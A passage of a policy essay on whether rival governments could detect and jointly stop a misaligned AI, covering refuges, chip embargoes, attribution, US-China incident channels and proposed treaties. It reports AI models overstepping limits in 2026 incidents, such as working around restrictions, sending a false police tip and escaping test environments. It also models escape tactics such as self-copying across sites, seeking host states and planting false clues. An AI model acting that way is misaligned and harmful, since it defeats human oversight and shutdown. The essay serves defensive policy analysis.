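Disabling one data centre is rarely enough, though. Suppose the ten actors together have a 97% chance of disabling any one site. If the AI has copies at 20 sites and the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling them all is 54%. With 100 sites, it is 5%. By copying itself, an AI can turn a task that one actor could do into one that requires success at every site.

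Detecting a plot also takes only one actor, if it has access to the right evidence. The developer has the best access, since it controls the logs and internal tests, and cloud companies can see some of what happens on their machines. Governments often have to rely on what the developer tells them. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that without better access, officials might not know that a catastrophically dangerous model existed until after its release. He recommends mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps permanent inspectors inside companies. Each would add an observer who might see what the others had missed. A host state could keep such observers out, so a plot that would be easy to detect elsewhere might go unnoticed there.

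Cutting off new chips needs more cooperation, but less than one might expect, because a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and depend on a handful of suppliers for equipment and memory. Halting fabrication, equipment supply or memory supply is enough to stop production, but if several firms serve the same stage, they must all refuse.

Suppose production has three stages, one with a single supplier and two with three suppliers each, and every supplier refuses with probability 0.7. The chance of cutting off the supply is 87%. If each stage had six suppliers, the chance would fall to 31%. This supports Peter Barnett's advice to keep the supply chain concentrated. A second complete supply chain in a rival country would be worse still, since it could keep producing when the first stopped.

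An embargo doesn't stop chips that are already installed, so it works best when it begins before an AI has found a host. States that expected an international ban might also stockpile chips in advance.

Denying an AI every refuge is the clearest weakest-link task. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for international agreements that leave no safe havens for misaligned AIs. This is difficult because a haven needs so little hardware. Peter Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

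*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in 2024 the United States had 67% of the AI data-centre capacity it identified worldwide, measured by electrical power. If companies follow their disclosed plans, the US share will be 73% in 2030, and the top ten countries together will have 93%. An agreement among those ten could cover nearly all the capacity and still leave many other countries where an AI might find refuge.

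The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) put the world's AI compute at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips. A host with one thousandth of that, or 15,000 chips, could run almost 1,900 copies of an AI if each copy needed eight, and it might have enough to train a successor. One modest host would therefore be enough for the AI to survive and keep working.

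A small refuge would probably not be enough for the AI to win. Opponents with most of the other chips could run far more AI systems of their own, as long as they trusted those systems enough to use them. The AI would need to attract more hosts, seize more chips or use its chips much more efficiently. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, two years from now 15,000 chips could do what would take 135,000 today, so a small refuge could become more dangerous without importing any chips.

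Even governments that agreed to deny the AI a refuge might be unable to prove that they had deleted every copy of it. Developers make many copies of a model during ordinary training, and Peter Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. If each government suspected the others of keeping a copy, it might conclude that deleting its own would achieve nothing.

The deterrent would be more likely to hold if it depended on fewer independent decisions. Peter Barnett thinks the United States and China could each bring their allies into an agreement, but that this would be harder if more states followed neither of them. If ten governments each had an independent 90% chance of acting, all ten would act 35% of the time. This would rise to 81% if they formed two blocs whose members acted together, and each bloc had a 90% chance of acting. A few countries outside the agreement might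 still give in to diplomatic pressure, sanctions or the threat of force. Barnett expects such pressure to stop working if those countries have enough untrackable chips.

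## Whether rivals would recognise the threat and respond together in time

Governments have to realise that they are dealing with a misaligned AI before they can try to stop it. In the examples with ten governments, they already knew. In a real crisis, officials might see failing computers, a denial from a foreign government and a company promising to fix a fault. They would have to work out what had happened before choosing whom to work with.

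### One event with several explanations

Suppose the computers that run several Japanese ports fail, and investigators trace the attack to a data centre in China. The Chinese government may have ordered it, or a Chinese company may have caused it unintentionally by testing an AI carelessly. The AI may also have acted for its own ends, perhaps to get money or to distract the people who could shut it down. Officials in Beijing would also suspect that Japan and the United States had exaggerated the evidence to get China's best AI switched off.

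| What a government believes | What it would probably do | Result if the AI is really acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| A rival used the AI as a weapon | Retaliate or threaten to | The states best placed to stop the AI fight each other |
| A company made a mistake | Ask the company for a fix and a report | The AI keeps running during the investigation |
| A rival wants a pretext | Reject the complaint and shield the AI | The AI gains a government's protection |
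| The AI is acting for itself | Seek a joint shutdown | The AI faces united opposition |

A response that suits one explanation of an attack can be harmful under another. If an AI attacked Japan on its own, Japan and China would have to share what they knew about the attack to shut the AI down together. But if China had ordered the attack, sharing that information would show China which Japanese defences had worked.

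Governments have had trouble identifying the source of software much simpler than a rising AI. In June 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia. It looked like criminal ransomware, but victims who paid the ransom could not recover their files. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months later. Their intelligence agencies may have known much sooner, but a government that needs other countries to act has to be ready to make its case to them.

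Attackers can plant false clues. The software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that imitated North Korean malware, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers with the attack. An AI with similar skills could leave traces pointing to whichever country its opponents already suspected.

The country where an AI is running might know more than anyone else and keep quiet. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. But an AI copying itself between data centres might produce nothing that neighbouring countries could detect. Even the host government might not know, since a company that had lost control of its best model would have reasons to hide this from officials.

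Even the developer might find it hard to tell an AI pursuing its own goals from a faulty product. When a model ignores a restriction to finish a task, its developers may not know whether it would do the same for a larger goal of its own. Most early incidents will probably have limited causes and do little harm, so officials who treat each one as a company's mistake will usually be right, but the habit could make them slow to recognise an incident that is more than that.

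Rivalry also makes a government want more evidence before it acts. Suppose that leaving a dangerous AI running would mean a loss of 100, and shutting down a harmless one would mean a loss of 10. If a shutdown always works, the government should order one when it puts the chance of danger above about 9%. If shutting down a harmless AI would also give a rival the lead, raising that loss to 40, the threshold rises to about 29%. If investigators' estimate starts at 5% and doubles every two weeks, the rivalry delays the shutdown by a little over three weeks.

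### What players did in crisis exercises

Researchers have used role-playing games to study how people might behave in such a crisis. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players represent governments and AI companies, and decide on policies and research as AI becomes more powerful.

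The games' facilitators found that races between players were destabilising, and that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Players often made international agreements but struggled to maintain them. These lessons come from the facilitators' observations, which do not measure how much any one rule or decision mattered. The games also predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are more useful as a record of how people bargain under pressure than as a guide to what current systems can do.

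In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, part of its *Infinite Potential* series (2025), participants played senior American officials facing a wave of cyberattacks whose source was unclear. Their response depended heavily on whether they blamed a human enemy or an AI that nobody controlled. Officials can threaten or bargain with a hostile government through ordinary diplomacy, but threats would achieve little if that government had no control over the AI either.

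In the tabletop game based on *AI 2027*, people play roles such as the American president, the Chinese leadership, the head of the leading company and the AIs. In one session, the players overcame their differences and shut the AI down internationally, as the first view in this debate predicts, but they still lost because they had acted too late.

Suppose an AI is running at one site when it first causes trouble, and the number of sites doubles every two weeks. Its opponents have a 97% chance of disabling any one site, as in the earlier example, and have to disable them all. If they act after eight weeks, there are 16 sites and the chance of complete success is 61%. If they need another four weeks to agree, there are 64 sites and the chance falls to 14%. Even if every government has joined by then, the delay has reduced their chance of success more than the wider support has improved it.

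The people running an exercise choose how fast the AI improves and what counts as losing, so the result of one session is weak evidence of how likely a late response is in reality. Players also know the game is about AI, so they will probably suspect an AI much sooner than a duty officer would on an ordinary night, when most alarms have other causes. On the other hand, real officials would have intelligence agencies, technical staff and weeks of meetings, while players may have only an afternoon to decide.

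Crisis exercises can reveal specific obstacles to a joint response. A team may discover that no player has the authority to close a data centre, or that it cannot share its best evidence without revealing a spy. A more rigorous study could run the same crisis many times, with a hotline between teams in half the sessions, and hide from the players whether a government or an AI was responsible. That would give some evidence of whether communication leads to earlier action or mostly to longer discussion.

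### How people responded to real incidents in 2026

In 2026, companies and governments had to respond to AI systems that had acted outside their limits. Anthropic reported on 9 October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

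In one of these cases, a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little damage. But it took two months for anyone to detect and report the model's action, which the police called "unacceptable". The delay is more worrying than the tip because it happened even though the developer had every log it needed and no foreign government was obstructing it. In the example above, one site could become 16 in two months.

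OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. One of the year's incidents involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. On 23 September the chief executives of all three companies were among the industry leaders who briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). OpenAI also called on governments and critical infrastructure operators worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing warnings.

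The European Commission treated the escapes as a question of whether companies had followed the law. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's powers.

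An investigation could reveal how the agents got out and give companies a reason to be more careful. Based on what the companies have disclosed, it is reasonable to place it in the second row of the table above. But European regulators have much less power over a model running inside an American laboratory that has never been on sale. They would need American help to stop it, and the US government might see the request as an attempt to hold back its companies.

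After a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, Andy Burnham said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that investigations were continuing but that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it. He ordered an investigation and a review of cyber defences across government. These measures make sense whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign state or an AI, and officials may have to respond before they know which.

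No government appears to have publicly treated one of these incidents as a danger that it shared with a rival. The incidents were small and the companies reported many of them themselves, so there was little for rivals to do together. The lack of a joint response therefore does not show that governments would fail to cooperate in a disaster. Governments did begin to discuss incidents as a category. A planned hotline between China and the United States would cover major risks such as AI agents that nobody controls, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

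### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The current AI talks between the United States and China began within their economic and trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under those consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington had produced agreements to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The countries would also speed up work on communications for military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

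The two governments described the agreement in slightly different words, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House wrote of a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents". This is probably only a difference of vocabulary, but it could matter in a crisis, because a developer could argue that an escaped agent of fairly ordinary ability was not superintelligent and so did not have to be reported.

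China's account of the September meeting also affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares this to a 2024 agreement in which both countries affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Control of an AI in everyday use is harder to define. Lonergan adds that China thinks of AI's dangers partly as threats to its regime and ruling party. Beijing might therefore regard a chatbot that helped dissidents as out of control, while Washington would not.

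In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could help the two governments recognise a threat, because each would better understand what the other's alarming results meant.

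Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's account, reprinted as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", though neither leader mentions one in Xinhua's account. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

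Bessent gave a more specific account the day after the summit, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

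If rival countries both required humans to be in charge of every major military operation, an AI's bid for power could be easier to recognise, because an attack that no human had ordered would be a clear sign that something had gone wrong. But an AI gathering power would have little reason to begin with an attack. It could steal money or copy itself to new data centres, and neither government would call that a major military operation.

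It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the two leaders discussed AI there, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session. On 24 November, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

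The channel needs rules that officials could not easily work out in the middle of a crisis. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished a list of questions from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The questions included which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

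### What the incident channel could and could not do

Lonergan regards the September agreement as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. It is a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other and fight by accident, but it does not limit AI development or provide for verification or enforcement. It could still be valuable, because a timely call might stop a government from retaliating against a country that had also lost control of the AI.

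The warning would have to be believable, though. Suppose the American government thinks there is a 90% chance that China ordered an attack and a 10% chance that an AI escaped. China then calls to say that it has lost control of an AI. Suppose China would make this call 80% of the time if an AI had escaped, and 20% of the time, as an excuse, if it had ordered the attack. After the call, the Americans should put the chance of an escape at about 31%, so they should still think it much more likely that China ordered the attack.

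Now suppose inspectors could examine the data centre's records, so that China could get away with the excuse only 1% of the time. The same call would then raise the estimated chance of an escape to about 90%. Verification would therefore make honest warnings much more useful, even if it never caught anyone lying. This would be hard to arrange because inspectors would need access to some of a rival's most valuable computers within hours, at a time when both countries feared an attack.

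A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows what a stronger promise might look like. Each country had to notify the other immediately of certain accidents involving nuclear weapons, and the country whose weapon was involved had to make every effort to make it harmless or destroy it. Nothing the United States and China have published about their AI channel includes a similar duty, so a country could report an escape promptly and then keep the original model running.

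The two governments would find it hard to accept a duty to shut an AI down permanently because of an early warning. They could start with a smaller step, such as disconnecting a suspect system from the internet for three days while both sides examined the evidence. If this meant a loss of only 2 when the alarm was false and worked as well as a shutdown when it was true, it would be worth doing at a 2% chance of danger, far below the 29% in the earlier example. Disconnection would work only before the AI had copied itself elsewhere, so the governments would have to agree on the trigger in advance.

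Rival governments would also have to be willing to talk to each other. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The two militaries already had a way to communicate, but China did not want to use it while angry. An AI might try to escape during a similar dispute, when each government would be inclined to see a warning from the other as another accusation.

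### Chip controls and mutual blame

The American government tightened its controls on AI chips as it prepared for the Shenzhen summit. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department acted three days before the leaders met, and that its measures covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards.

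Controls like these could make it easier to contain an AI. A country with fewer advanced chips has less computing power to offer an AI it hosts. Overseas data centres that must apply for licences may also have to keep better records of their customers, which would help investigators look for an escaped system.

But the controls give China a reason to build a supply chain that no foreign government can cut off. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it succeeds, an embargo on new chips will be much less useful against a dangerous AI.

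They also make it harder to believe a warning. Suppose American officials tell Beijing that the best Chinese model is misaligned and must be switched off. Washington has just restricted the chips that would be used to train that model's successor, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". A Chinese official would have good reasons to suspect a pretext, even if the warning were true.

Bessent's remarks show how warnings about dangerous AI can mix with competition between countries. He said that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, but in the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. The attacks may well be real, but describing a rival's models as dangerous in general makes it harder to say later that one of them is dangerous in a new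 and different way. China's foreign ministry had dismissed American suspicions of spying around Nvidia's chief executive as "a smear".

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts in the same article thought modest steps were more likely. The events of the autumn fit this forecast, as the two governments agreed on a phone line while they fought over chips. But switching off a valuable AI at the other government's request would require much more trust.

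Governments could reduce the conflict by separating emergency measures from trade policy. The United States could promise in advance not to use a temporary shutdown in China to impose new chip controls or advance its own models, and China could make the same promise about a shutdown in the United States. Such promises would be hard to enforce, but a government that broke a public one would face some consequences. The other side would also have one less reason to treat a warning as a trick.

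### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Stronger agreements could involve more countries. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI does good and is kept from bad actors.

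The second and third guardrails would help rivals recognise the threat. If developers everywhere had to report incidents quickly, a government could compare a new case with earlier ones instead of relying on a rival's explanation. Independent experts might also be more believable than Washington or Beijing. Britain plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December, and has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute.

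The first guardrail requires something nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government could therefore sign in good faith and still be unable to keep its promise. It might be better to specify what a country must do when it can no longer tell whether an AI is under control.

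Burnham's announcement does not say what would happen to a state that refused to join. The G20 includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, so an agreement among all its members would cover several of the countries that shelter Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's scenario. It would leave out Iran, Pakistan and North Korea. A state that refused might lose access to British expertise and some international goodwill, but these would matter little to a government that expected an AI to make it a great power. A state could also sign the agreement and secretly host an AI, and the four guardrails as published do not give foreign inspectors the right to check.

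American support is uncertain too. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The United States could accept a compact that stated principles and left each government to apply them. That would be easier to negotiate than a treaty with inspections, and some common definitions would be better than none. But it would give an AI only weak evidence that its opponents would act together.

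### A verified ban on superintelligence

Other proposals would stop the most dangerous systems from being built. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement is a few lines long and does not explain how a ban would work.

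In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used to train AI and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence. Because the members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how they were used. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

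A ban of this kind would make the threat much easier to recognise. Inspectors would check whether a data centre was running a prohibited training job, and would not have to judge an AI's intentions or the honesty of a company's explanation for strange test results. A government might still dispute the evidence, but this would be more like arguing over whether a factory is making a banned weapon.

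The limits would be less effective against an AI that already existed. In the earlier example, one copy of a frontier model needs eight chips, so two copies could run on 16 without crossing the monitoring threshold. The agreement would have to begin before anyone lost control of a very capable model. Otherwise, inspectors would also need ways to find small, scattered systems.

Unlike the Manchester Compact, the draft agreement includes measures for dealing with states that refuse to join. Members would encourage these states to join while withholding chips from them and imposing sanctions, and could eventually use sabotage or military force against a dangerous project. This might work well against a small country that imported all its chips. It would be much more dangerous against Russia, and would fail if the United States or China refused, since each would have to enforce the ban on the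 other.

If the coalition threatened force against states that refused to join its ban, a frightened government could turn to an AI that offered to defend it. The coalition would be more likely to win these states over if it first gave them benefits such as safe AI services, a share in the inspections and a promise that no member would gain a lead under the ban.

The institute acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. A serious incident might create it, as Chernobyl led states to adopt within five months a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. But Chernobyl was clearly an accident. An AI incident that looked like an attack could instead lead each side to build more AI to defend itself.
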